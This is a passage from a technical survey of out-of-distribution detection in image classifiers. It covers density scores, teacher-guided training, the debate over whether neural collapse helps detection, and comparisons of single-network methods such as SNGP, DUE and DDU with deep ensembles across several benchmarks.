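Invertible networks can't discard information before the final classification step. They can also assign a probability density to the input by combining the density of the features with a term for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around the input. Low density should indicate an unfamiliar input. Postels and colleagues note that this approach strongly constrains the network, can make training difficult, and still fails on some OOD data.

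One reason is that an input can have high density without being typical. Suppose a model describes images as 3,072 independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution. Density is highest where all the numbers are zero, and the log density there is about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample. Yet the model would almost never generate anything close to that point, because nearly all samples lie about 55 units from it. An unusually plain image near the centre could therefore score as more familiar than the training images.

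Density also depends on the choice of coordinates. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. Squaring every value loses no information, but it makes the density at 0.01 (the square of 0.1) nine times the density at 0.81 (the square of 0.9). Preserving information is therefore not enough to determine which inputs count as unfamiliar, and a density score needs suitable coordinates much as a distance score needs a suitable metric.

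### Borrowing a metric from a broader model

*Beyond the Class Subspace* measures the loss of domain features on eight single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images and photographs of food, and proposes a remedy. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after ordinary training their effective rank was close to the number of classes on six of the datasets. It was 5.2 for colon tissue, which has six classes. This leaves few directions in which an image from another domain could stand out.

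The remedy, teacher-guided training, uses the general-purpose vision model DINOv2 as a teacher:

1. Run each training image through the teacher, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Remove the directions in which the class averages differ from the teacher's features. The remainder $r$ describes variation within the classes, such as texture and style.
3. Train the classifier to predict the label and, through a small extra network $h$, the direction of $r$ from its own features $z$. The loss is $L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,[1 - \cos(h(z), r)]$, where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy and $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments.
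4. Discard the teacher and $h$. The finished classifier costs no more to run than before.

The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's false-alarm rate when it catches 95% of unfamiliar images, averaged over the eight datasets. A random score would have a false-alarm rate of 95%.

| Features | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
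| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training with labels | 32.0% | 80.8% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned and teacher-guided | 21.5% | 64.2% |
| DINOv2 teacher alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Teacher guidance nearly halved the ResNet-50's false alarms for other domains and also helped with new classes. Contrastive training with labels did worse than ordinary training, probably because it pulls all images of a class together, which rewards the network for discarding the differences between them.

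The teacher's own features are the clearest evidence that no single metric suits every kind of novelty. They separated other domains almost perfectly but were the worst of all for new classes. For colon tissue, the teacher wrongly flagged 0.35% of familiar slides in the test with other domains and 100% in the test with new tissue types. A developer with enough compute to run a second network might do better to keep the teacher for detecting other domains and use the classifier's features for detecting new classes.

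Like a reconstruction loss, the extra term uses only training images, so it doesn't guarantee that the features will respond to a new domain. It still works, possibly because it compares features by their cosine. Unlike squared error, the cosine depends only on direction, so small variations in the teacher's features can count as much as large ones. The teacher also supplies a prior, learned from its broad training data, about which visual differences tend to matter.

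A low effective rank doesn't reliably predict poor detection. The ratio of effective rank to number of classes was similar for clothing (0.88) and food (0.97), but with ordinary training, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged 6% of familiar clothing images and 52% of familiar food images in the tests with other domains. Detection seems to depend on which directions the representation keeps, as well as how many.

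Keeping these extra differences raised accuracy on five of the eight datasets, including by 7.7 percentage points for rocks and 4.8 for food, and barely changed it on two. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses, possibly because the classes depend on fine differences in posture that compete with the texture and style the teacher adds.

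## Does neural collapse help or hurt the detection of unfamiliar inputs?

Some researchers encourage neural collapse, in which the features of each training class shrink to a single point, because tight clusters should make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Others blame it for missed detections. The two sides often measure different layers and use different detection scores, which partly explains why they disagree.

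### Four properties

Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. They studied networks whose training continued long after the networks had fitted the training set, and found four properties:

1. The features of each class vary less and less around their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and spread out at equal angles that are as wide as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two of them is $-1/(C-1)$.
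3. The output layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The usual measure of the first property compares the variation within classes to the variation between them:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance of the features within a class, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works for matrices without an ordinary inverse. A lower value means more collapse.

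Suppose three classes have their means at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These points form an equilateral triangle, the ideal arrangement for three classes. If the features of each class have a standard deviation of 0.3 in both directions, NC1 is 0.12. If the standard deviation falls to 0.03, NC1 falls to 0.0012.

In 2025, Peter Súkeník and colleagues proved that neural collapse is approximately optimal for deep residual networks and transformers, and that the approximation improves with depth. Their proof assumes layer normalization and a penalty on large weights. It concerns the lowest possible training loss, which real training may not reach.

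### Tight clusters and unfamiliar inputs

Neural collapse concerns the features of training data, while feature collapse concerns where unfamiliar inputs land, so either can occur without the other. In the three-class example, an unfamiliar input with features at (0.7, 0) lies 0.3 from the nearest class mean. That distance is only one standard deviation with the looser clusters, so the input looks ordinary, but it is ten standard deviations with the tighter ones. Neural collapse therefore helps detection if the input stays at (0.7, 0). But the training that tightens the clusters may also move the input's features to the class mean at (1, 0), and then no score based on these features can detect it. NC1 is the same whether or not the input moves, because it doesn't depend on unfamiliar inputs.

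Theory alone therefore can't tell us whether neural collapse helps. It depends on whether training pulls unfamiliar inputs in along with the familiar ones.

### Inducing collapse early

In *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) made one change to DDU, the method that fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. They divided every feature vector by its length during training. The classifier can then use only the direction of the features, so the class means spread apart and the features cluster around them sooner. By nearly every measure, their networks had collapsed more after 60 passes through the data than ordinary networks had after 350.

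One study trained 15 networks per setting on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. With a ResNet-18, 60 passes through the training data with normalized features gave a higher average AUROC than 350 passes without normalization. The worst run's AUROC rose by 0.047, while accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. With a ResNet-50, 100 passes raised the worst run's AUROC by 0.024, but the average was about 0.01 lower than after 350 passes. Faster training and fewer bad runs were therefore more consistent benefits than a higher average AUROC.

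Normalizing the features changes more than the degree of collapse, so Haas and colleagues also tested collapse directly. They took 15 ordinary ResNet-18s after 50 training passes and continued training them in two ways, with the usual cross-entropy loss and with a loss made up only of collapse measures. After two more passes, the average AUROC rose by 0.008 with cross-entropy and by 0.038 with the collapse loss. The average gain with cross-entropy never exceeded 0.017 in 20 passes.

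This is the most direct evidence that collapse can help, although the collapse runs also used larger batches. But nearly all the networks trained on the collapse loss got worse again after about seven passes, and no measure of collapse correlated directly with AUROC. Similarly, in ordinary training, AUROC rose as the angles between class means became more equal, with an absolute correlation of 0.89 over all 350 passes, but the relationship disappeared after pass 150.

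### Collapse in one layer and variety in another

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) argue that collapse helps detection but harms transfer, the reuse of features to classify new kinds of images. They therefore divide the network into an encoder, whose features should stay varied, and a projector, whose features should collapse.

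To keep the encoder's features varied, they add a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \min_{i \ne n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i \rVert$$

The vectors $\bar z_n$ are the features of the $N$ images in a batch, rescaled to length 1. If two images have nearly the same features, the logarithm of their distance is very negative, so the loss is large. The projector has two layers with fixed weights in the symmetric pattern of the second property, and it also rescales its output to length 1.

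They trained three architectures on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. For detection they used the energy score, which is computed from the logits, not from distances between features. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so a random score would miss 95%. Transfer error is the error rate of a simple classifier trained on the features to recognise the new classes.

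| Network and features | NC1 | Unfamiliar images missed | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary | 0.77 | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18, ordinary | 1.11 | 97.4% | 49.4% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-T, ordinary | 2.47 | 90.2% | 52.7% |
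| ViT-T, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-T, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In every divided network, the projector's features were more collapsed than the encoder's. They were better for detecting unfamiliar images but transferred less well. Harun and colleagues also found that, across the layers of a VGG17, greater collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse transfer (0.60).

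The comparison with ordinary networks doesn't fit this account as well. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet18 collapsed more than the corresponding encoders but missed more unfamiliar images. The ordinary ViT-T, a small transformer, collapsed slightly more than the projector and also missed more. The projector's design matters too. With one layer instead of two, the VGG17 projector had a slightly lower NC1 (0.375 against 0.393) but missed 87.4% of unfamiliar images. Something besides tight clusters must therefore contribute to the improvement. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet18 are weak baselines because they did no better than chance.

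The result for transfer seems more secure. It also fits the low effective rank that *Beyond the Class Subspace* found after ordinary training.

### Detectors that use the geometry

Other researchers keep training unchanged and use the geometry of collapse to design a detection score. NECO, which Mouïn Ben Ammar and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how much of a feature vector lies in the main directions of the training features. NCI, by Litian Liu and Yao Qin, measures the angle between an input's feature vector and the weight vector of the predicted class, and can also use the feature vector's length.

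Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, start from the Mahalanobis distance to each class mean. A familiar input should be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances should vary a lot. They rescale the features to length 1 and score each input by

$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha\,\text{Var}_c[d_c(x)]$$

where $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ and a high score means familiar. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance.

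With ordinary squared distances and full collapse, the three-class example shows what the variance adds. Suppose the features have a third dimension, at right angles to the plane of the class means:

| Position of the features | Squared distances to the class means | Smallest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a class mean | 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Halfway between two classes | 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| At right angles to the plane | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

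The variance falls only when the features leave the plane of the class means. Under full collapse, it is proportional to the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the plane, so it contains much the same information as NECO's score. It can't distinguish an input halfway between two classes from a familiar one. This may partly explain why the variance alone had an AUROC of only 0.599 on ImageNet.

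Kim and Yoon prove that familiar inputs have a higher variance if unfamiliar ones are nearly at right angles to every class mean. With 1,000 fully collapsed classes, their cosine with each mean would have to be below about 0.03. Neural collapse doesn't imply this, so the theorem assumes part of what detection depends on. However, Kim and Yoon also measured the share of the features that lies in the space of the class means. The average share was higher for familiar inputs in all 22 combinations of network and dataset where the features had at least as many dimensions as there were classes.

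On ImageNet, MahaVar had an average AUROC of 0.886 across three networks and five sets of unfamiliar images. The same Mahalanobis detector without the variance term reached 0.878, and the better version of NCI reached 0.852. The variance term added 0.012 for both ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-B, but only 0.003 for the transformer ViT-B. ViT-B has 768 features, too few for 1,000 class means to spread out at equal angles. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ using unfamiliar images from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test sets, so the small gains may be slightly overstated.

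NECO did worse in a comparison in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026). With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its average AUROC was 0.750, against 0.839 for the distance to a near neighbour in feature space. It detected textures well (0.957) but photographs of plants and animals poorly (0.694).

These detectors show that the geometry contains useful information, but they leave open whether more collapse would improve detection, because none of the comparisons varies the degree of collapse while keeping the network the same.

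### When tighter clusters hurt

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each training image's features and the centre of its class. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used a small network to combine Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class means and softmax entropy into a final score. The penalty raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5, but the average AUROC for detecting house numbers, CIFAR-100 and random noise was 0.937 with the penalty and 0.948 without it.

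Each figure comes from a single training run. In five runs with the penalty, the average AUROC varied from 0.921 to 0.945, so chance could explain much of the difference. The result on CIFAR-100 is somewhat stronger, because the AUROC was 0.896 with the penalty and 0.908 without it, and the standard deviation over the five runs was only 0.004. Ray also used house numbers to train the small network, so CIFAR-100 is the fairer test of unfamiliar images.

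Ray suggests that tight clusters leave less room between classes and make the covariance matrix unreliable. Lack of room is an unlikely explanation, because Mahalanobis distance measures the gaps between classes relative to the spread within them, and CenterLoss made those gaps relatively larger. An unreliable covariance matrix is more plausible. Unlike the methods of Haas and colleagues, CenterLoss pulls each class together without spreading the class means at equal angles, so any harm from CenterLoss would not necessarily extend to neural collapse as a whole.

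### Blindness to simple patterns

Peng and colleagues attribute a different failure to neural collapse. They found that some detectors miss very simple images, such as handwritten digits, even when they do well on more complex ones. They argue that collapse concentrates feature variation in a few main directions. An unfamiliar image may differ from the training data mostly in the other directions, where its deviation is too small to affect the total distance.

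Suppose familiar images typically lie 0.3 from a near neighbour in the main directions and 0.01 in the others, while an unfamiliar image lies 0.3 away in the main directions and 0.1 in the others, ten times the usual amount. The unfamiliar image's total distance is 0.316, compared with 0.300 for a familiar image, and ordinary variation can easily hide the difference.

Their method, D-KNN, measures the two parts separately:

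1. Rescale the features to length 1 and find the main directions of the training features.
2. Split each feature vector into a part along these directions and a remainder.
3. Measure the distance to a near neighbour for each part.
4. Subtract the average of these distances on the training data, divide by their standard deviation, and average the two results.

The table gives the AUROC of four scores on one wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100. KNN is the near-neighbour distance without the split, and the last column shows the average AUROC over seven sets of unfamiliar images.

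| Score | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.998 | 0.714 | 0.728 | 0.860 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.434 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.717 |
| KNN | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.897 | 0.915 |
| D-KNN | 0.993 | 0.934 | 0.917 | 0.937 |

D-KNN works well here, but the results don't support collapse as the cause. The energy score detects the digits almost perfectly, so the network's final features still distinguish them from familiar images. The Mahalanobis distance already magnifies small deviations in directions where the features vary little, yet it does worse than chance on the digits. In a DenseNet trained on the same data, plain KNN also detected the digits well (0.986, against 0.981 for D-KNN).

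The argument also works only while collapse is incomplete. In the example, the typical distance of 0.3 in the main directions hides the deviation. Full collapse would reduce this distance to zero for familiar images, so even a small deviation in the other directions would be obvious.

Peng and colleagues also report a contrary result. Contrastive training with labels, which they say often collapses the features more than cross-entropy does, raised the average AUROC of plain KNN on CIFAR-10 from 0.947 to 0.977. But the same kind of training made detection worse in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which used a Mahalanobis detector.

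### Sources of the conflict

The choice of score explains part of the conflict. Every row in the table above uses the same network, so the degree of collapse is constant. Yet energy is the best score for digits and the worst for house numbers, with differences much larger than any that Ray or Haas and colleagues report from changing the training. Researchers who use only one score can therefore easily mistake a weakness of that score for an effect of collapse.

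The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD explains less. MahaVar's variance term raised AUROC by about 0.014 on the two near-OOD sets and by 0 to 0.011 on the three far-OOD sets. CenterLoss seemed to hurt detection on both house numbers (far-OOD) and CIFAR-100 (near-OOD). The same scores also behave very differently on handwritten digits and house numbers, although both are far-OOD.

The amount of collapse probably matters too. Haas and colleagues found that a little training directly for collapse improved detection, but more made it worse. Tightening loose clusters may at first separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, until the network starts to discard the differences that set the unfamiliar ones apart. That would reconcile several results, but nobody has shown where the turning point is or whether it is similar across networks.

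Detection can also depend on which layers supply the features. Ray's detector normally combines features from an early and a late layer. Without the early layer, its AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.899 on house numbers but hardly changed on CIFAR-100. Early layers respond more to texture and colour, which may reveal a different kind of image even if the final features don't. These results again come from single runs.

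### Using a layer that has not collapsed

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, take advantage of the differences between layers. Instead of retraining a network to prevent collapse, they look for an earlier layer where it has not yet happened:

1. For each layer, compute the variation within classes as a share of the total variation. Also measure how accurately the nearest class mean predicts the label.
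2. Among the layers where the share is above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If its share is very close to 0.2, include the next layer as well.
3. Compress the output of the chosen layer to a shorter vector, since early layers can have very large outputs.
4. Fit a Gaussian to each class to detect unfamiliar inputs, and a linear classifier to predict the labels of familiar ones.

In the three-class example, where the class means are 1.73 apart, a share of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35. The accuracy requirement matters because the first layers vary widely but hardly separate the classes.

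In the same measurements, the share stayed above 0.2 until the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalization. Without spectral normalization, the share fell below 0.2 earlier, but some of the layers before that point were already about as accurate as the last one. Using one of those layers might therefore replace spectral normalization.

Jimenez and Katzfuss tested this on the mixture of clean and ambiguous digits that Mukhoti and colleagues built, with clothing as the unfamiliar images. For a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, using the earlier layer raised the AUROC of the feature density from 0.93 to 1.00. A ResNet-18 reached 0.99 whether it used the final layer, an earlier layer or spectral normalization, so the test was too easy to show any difference between them.

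For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the expected calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Part of the improvement in calibration may come from the new classifier, which accounts for uncertainty in its weights, rather than from the choice of layer.

The cutoff of 0.2 is a rule of thumb based only on familiar images. A layer can pass the test because its features vary along one direction, yet fail to capture the direction in which an unfamiliar image differs. The method also seems to contradict Harun and colleagues, who got better detection from more collapsed layers, but each result could be right for the score it used. Harun and colleagues used energy scores, which benefit from clear separation between classes, while a Gaussian density needs features that still vary in informative directions.

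### Separating collapse from its side effects

A better test would vary the degree of collapse in otherwise identical networks by several methods, such as longer training, normalized features and CenterLoss. Researchers would save each network at many points during training and apply the energy score, a near-neighbour distance and a Gaussian density to several layers. They would need enough runs to distinguish differences of about 0.01 from chance. They would also need to use both digits and closely related classes as unfamiliar images.

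They would also have to track where the unfamiliar images land as the clusters tighten, because NC1 does not measure this. If those images move towards the class means at the same rate as the familiar ones, collapse gives a detector no advantage. If they move more slowly, collapse helps, and developers could stop training when the unfamiliar images start to catch up.

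## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: single networks against ensembles

The SNGP, DUE and DDU papers all test how well their methods and deep ensembles separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Neither the single networks nor the ensembles did better on every test, and many of the differences were small.

### The developers' own comparisons

The table shows AUROCs from three comparisons, all using 28-layer wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The far-OOD test uses images of house numbers, and the near-OOD test uses CIFAR-100, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10. For the DUE comparison, the table gives training time relative to a plain softmax network. For the other two, it gives the number of networks trained.

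| Test by the developers of | Method | Training cost | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | Plain network | 1× | 0.932 | – |
| DUE | DUQ | 3.5× | 0.940 | – |
| DUE | SNGP | 1× | 0.940 | – |
| DUE | DUE | 1× | 0.958 | – |
| DUE | Ensemble of five | 5× | 0.967 | – |
| DDU | Plain network | 1 network | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DDU | DUQ | 1 network | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| DDU | SNGP | 1 network | 0.940 | 0.911 |
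| DDU | DDU | 1 network | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| DDU | Ensemble of five | 5 networks | 0.977 | 0.921 |
| SNGP | Plain network | 1 network | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| SNGP | SNGP | 1 network | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | Ensemble of ten | 10 networks | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| SNGP | Ensemble of SNGPs | Several networks | 0.967 | 0.920 |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that DUE achieved about three quarters of the ensemble's improvement over a plain network, with a fifth of the training computation. The remaining gap of 0.009 could be due to chance, since both figures have a standard error of 0.005. Mukhoti and colleagues found that DDU matched an ensemble on house numbers and did slightly worse on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, DDU scored 0.911 and the ensemble scored 0.901.

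SNGP's developers see ensembles and distance awareness as complementary. Ensemble members learn different features, while SNGP makes each member's output respond to distance. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of SNGPs did better than either approach alone. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, the ensemble scored higher than a single SNGP on the near-OOD test (0.819 against 0.798) but slightly lower on house numbers (0.838 against 0.846).

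AugMix adds randomly altered copies of the training images. A single plain network trained with AugMix reached 0.958 on house numbers and 0.923 on CIFAR-100, better than the ensemble of ten plain networks on both. Changing the training images therefore improved detection more than training nine extra networks. The reported results don't include an ensemble trained with AugMix, which might do better still.

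The results were similar outside images. In one test, the model had to recognise requests to a chatbot that fell outside the 150 services it covers. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.969, an ensemble 0.964 and a plain network 0.897. For DNA sequences from newly discovered classes of bacteria, the figures were 0.672, 0.671 and 0.640 in the same order, too low for either SNGP or the ensemble to be a reliable detector.

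### Closely related classes

Single networks tend to do better against ensembles when the unfamiliar inputs are very different from the training data. When SNGP's developers trained it on CIFAR-10, it beat the ensemble of ten by 0.013 on house numbers and lost by 0.012 on CIFAR-100. When they trained it on CIFAR-100, it won by 0.034 on house numbers and lost by 0.016 on CIFAR-10. DDU's small deficit on CIFAR-100 fits this pattern, but its lead on Tiny ImageNet does not.

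A likely reason is that an image from a closely related class shares many features with the training images. A network trained on cars and trucks has learned to respond to wheels and a cab, so it may give a tractor features close to those of a truck, which makes the distance to the training features small. Several networks may still disagree about whether the tractor is a car or a truck, because their decision boundaries differ slightly.

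The pattern isn't universal. In Mukhoti and colleagues' test, SNGP trailed the ensemble by 0.037 on house numbers but only 0.010 on CIFAR-100.

### ImageNet-O

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They compared DDU with an ensemble of three:

| Architecture | Softmax entropy | Ensemble, total entropy | Ensemble, disagreement | DDU |
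|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.580 | 0.632 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.566 | 0.517 |

Softmax entropy did no better than chance, largely because Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built the set by keeping unfamiliar images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of the ImageNet classes. If a fifth of all unfamiliar images fool a network in this way, a test containing only that fifth will make softmax scores look useless, even when the scores catch most of the rest.

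The selection also puts the ensemble's total entropy at a disadvantage, because networks trained in the same way tend to be confident about many of the same images. It hurts disagreement and feature density less, because they depend less directly on confidence. ImageNet-O therefore shows that DDU can detect some images that softmax misses, but not how much better DDU would be on unfamiliar images in general. DDU is also weak on ImageNet-O in absolute terms. With a ResNet-50, it ranks a familiar image as more unfamiliar than an ImageNet-O image in about 41% of pairs.

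The ensemble's disagreement clearly beat DDU with VGG-16, which has no residual connections. This supports Mukhoti and colleagues' view that density needs a suitable feature extractor, so an ensemble may be the safer choice when developers can't change the architecture.

### Why the same method gets different scores

Ensemble scores vary more between research groups than different methods' scores do within some comparisons. On house numbers, ensembles of five scored 0.967 and 0.977, but an ensemble of ten scored 0.947. That range of 0.030 is more than three times the gap between DUE and the ensemble it was compared with.

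Part of the variation probably comes from the choice of score. SNGP's developers used the largest softmax probability in their main tests, while the other two groups used the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. SNGP's developers also report that a score based on the total size of the logits reached 0.984 on house numbers, compared with 0.960 for the largest probability. In Mukhoti and colleagues' test, the ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.921 to 0.913 when they used disagreement instead of total entropy, which was enough to remove its lead over DDU.

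A method also tends to do best in its developers' own tests. SNGP beat a plain network on house numbers by 0.014 in its developers' test and by 0.008 in the DUE comparison, but was 0.004 behind in the DDU comparison. DUQ led by 0.021 when van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced it and by 0.008 when they compared it with DUE, but Mukhoti and colleagues found it 0.007 behind. This can happen without anyone acting unfairly, because developers know which settings their own method needs and may stop adjusting a rival method once it works reasonably well.

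Surveys can pass on this bias. Gillis and Trappenberg, for example, base their top rating for DUQ, DDU and DUE on the paper that introduced DDU. They caution that results from a method's own developers should be checked against standardized benchmarks.

House numbers are so unlike CIFAR-10 images that even a plain network detects most of them, which leaves little room for improvement. A difference of a few thousandths in AUROC on this one pair of datasets is weak evidence of how a method would handle a new kind of vehicle or an unusual medical scan.

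### A broader benchmark

*probly* provides a more independent comparison because its developers did not create DUQ, SNGP or DDU. It tests more than 20 methods, each trained three times. It trains ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tunes pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 20 passes through the data.

The near-OOD images for ImageNet come from SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard contains classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet classes. NINCO contains 5,879 images that its creators inspected one by one, because older test sets had included ImageNet objects by mistake. The far-OOD images are textures, along with photographs of plants and animals from the website iNaturalist.

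| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Plain network, temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
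| Same ensemble, credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU still outperforms a plain network. It roughly matches the ensemble on both tests, although training one network takes about half an hour and training an ensemble takes about five. DUQ and SNGP do worse than a plain network, which contradicts the survey's top rating for DUQ and the results SNGP's developers reported.

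The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble and changes only the score. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all possible predictions within these ranges.

The credal score is more sensitive than mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement, to a single member that disagrees with the rest. Suppose nine members predict (0.9, 0.1) and one predicts (0.1, 0.9). Mutual information is 0.15. The credal score is 0.37, the same as if the members were split evenly, because the range of predicted probabilities is the same. On CIFAR-10, the credal score raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.017 on near-OOD images and 0.024 on far-OOD images, which puts the ensemble clearly ahead of DDU without extra training. Any claim that one network matches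 an ensemble therefore depends on how the ensemble's predictions are scored.

### Why the ranking changes on ImageNet

DDU did much worse than a plain network on near-OOD images for ImageNet, scoring 0.681 against 0.777. This may be because DDU had too few examples to estimate its covariance matrices well, as ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features. DDU still beat the plain network on far-OOD images, perhaps because they lie far enough from the training data that poor covariance estimates don't matter.

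The pretrained weights may also have put both methods at a disadvantage. Spectral normalization had only 20 passes to reshape features the network had already learned without it. The ensemble members all started from the same weights, so they may have disagreed less than networks trained from scratch. An ensemble on ImageNet took about 25 hours to train, compared with 3 for a single network, but scored only 0.006 higher than a plain network on near-OOD images.

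Two simple additions to a plain network did as well as the ensemble or nearly as well. Temperature scaling reached 0.788 on near-OOD images, slightly above the ensemble's 0.783. A Laplace approximation, which SNGP uses to estimate uncertainty about its weights, matched the ensemble on both tests when applied to a plain network. Neither addition preserves distances between inputs. On CIFAR-10, however, the Laplace approximation did slightly worse than a plain network, so its success on ImageNet may not carry over to other data.

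BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer resources than a full ensemble because its members share most of their weights, scored 0.751 and 0.761 on ImageNet. Both scores are lower than the plain network's, which is consistent with the earlier finding that BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagree.

Independent benchmarks also have weaknesses, since a team that tests so many methods can't tune each one as carefully as its developers would. NatPN, the density-based method from the tests of residual connections, had an AUROC of only 0.220 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.780. Unsuitable settings or an implementation fault could cause such a result, although Charpentier and colleagues also found that NatPN's density can rank unfamiliar images the wrong way round.

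### Computing SNGP's probabilities

SNGP's weak results may also depend on how the benchmark turns logits into probabilities. *probly* estimates SNGP's uncertainty by drawing 100 random sets of logits. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, point out that such estimates are noisy, and that the computation needed to reach a given precision grows in proportion to the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, 10,000 random logits make only ten complete sets.

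They replace the softmax with a function that needs no random draws. For class $c$, with a logit of mean $m_c$ and variance $v_c$, one version of their formula is

$$p_c \approx \frac{s\left(m_c/\sqrt{1+\pi v_c/8}\right)}{\sum_j s\left(m_j/\sqrt{1+\pi v_j/8}\right)}$$

where $s$ is the sigmoid function. This extends the two-class shortcut from the section on Gaussian process output layers to any number of classes. Suppose three classes have mean logits of 4, −4 and −4. With no variance, the first class gets a probability of 0.96. With a variance of 20 for every logit, it gets 0.66, and the other two get 0.17 each.

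The formula is approximate, but Mucsányi and colleagues prove that the part of its error from the sigmoid shortcut doesn't grow with the number of classes. They also approximate the whole distribution over probabilities, which gives a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty without random draws.

In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a new output function reportedly gave better uncertainty estimates than softmax and random draws. The tests used SNGP, the Laplace approximation and a method that models label noise. Comparisons that rely on random draws may therefore understate SNGP's performance. The network must be trained with the new function, so developers can't simply add it to an existing SNGP.

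### Comparing methods at equal cost

Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods using equal compute where possible, because ensembles gain much of their apparent advantage from extra training. None of the comparisons above gives a single network as much compute as the whole ensemble. A developer with enough compute for ten training runs could instead train one larger network, or use some of that compute to find better data augmentation. The AugMix results suggest that this could make up for much of an ensemble's advantage.

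Some developers also care less about the computation needed for training than about the computation needed for each prediction. In a system that has to respond quickly, such as one in a car, running ten networks on every input may be impractical, however little computation the ensemble took to train. But if a system handles only a few cases a day, such as difficult medical scans, ten predictions per case add very little computation, and even a small improvement in detection may justify it.

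## Deciding when to defer: single networks against ensembles

A system that defers should hand over the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough, because a network also misclassifies some familiar inputs and classifies some unfamiliar ones correctly.

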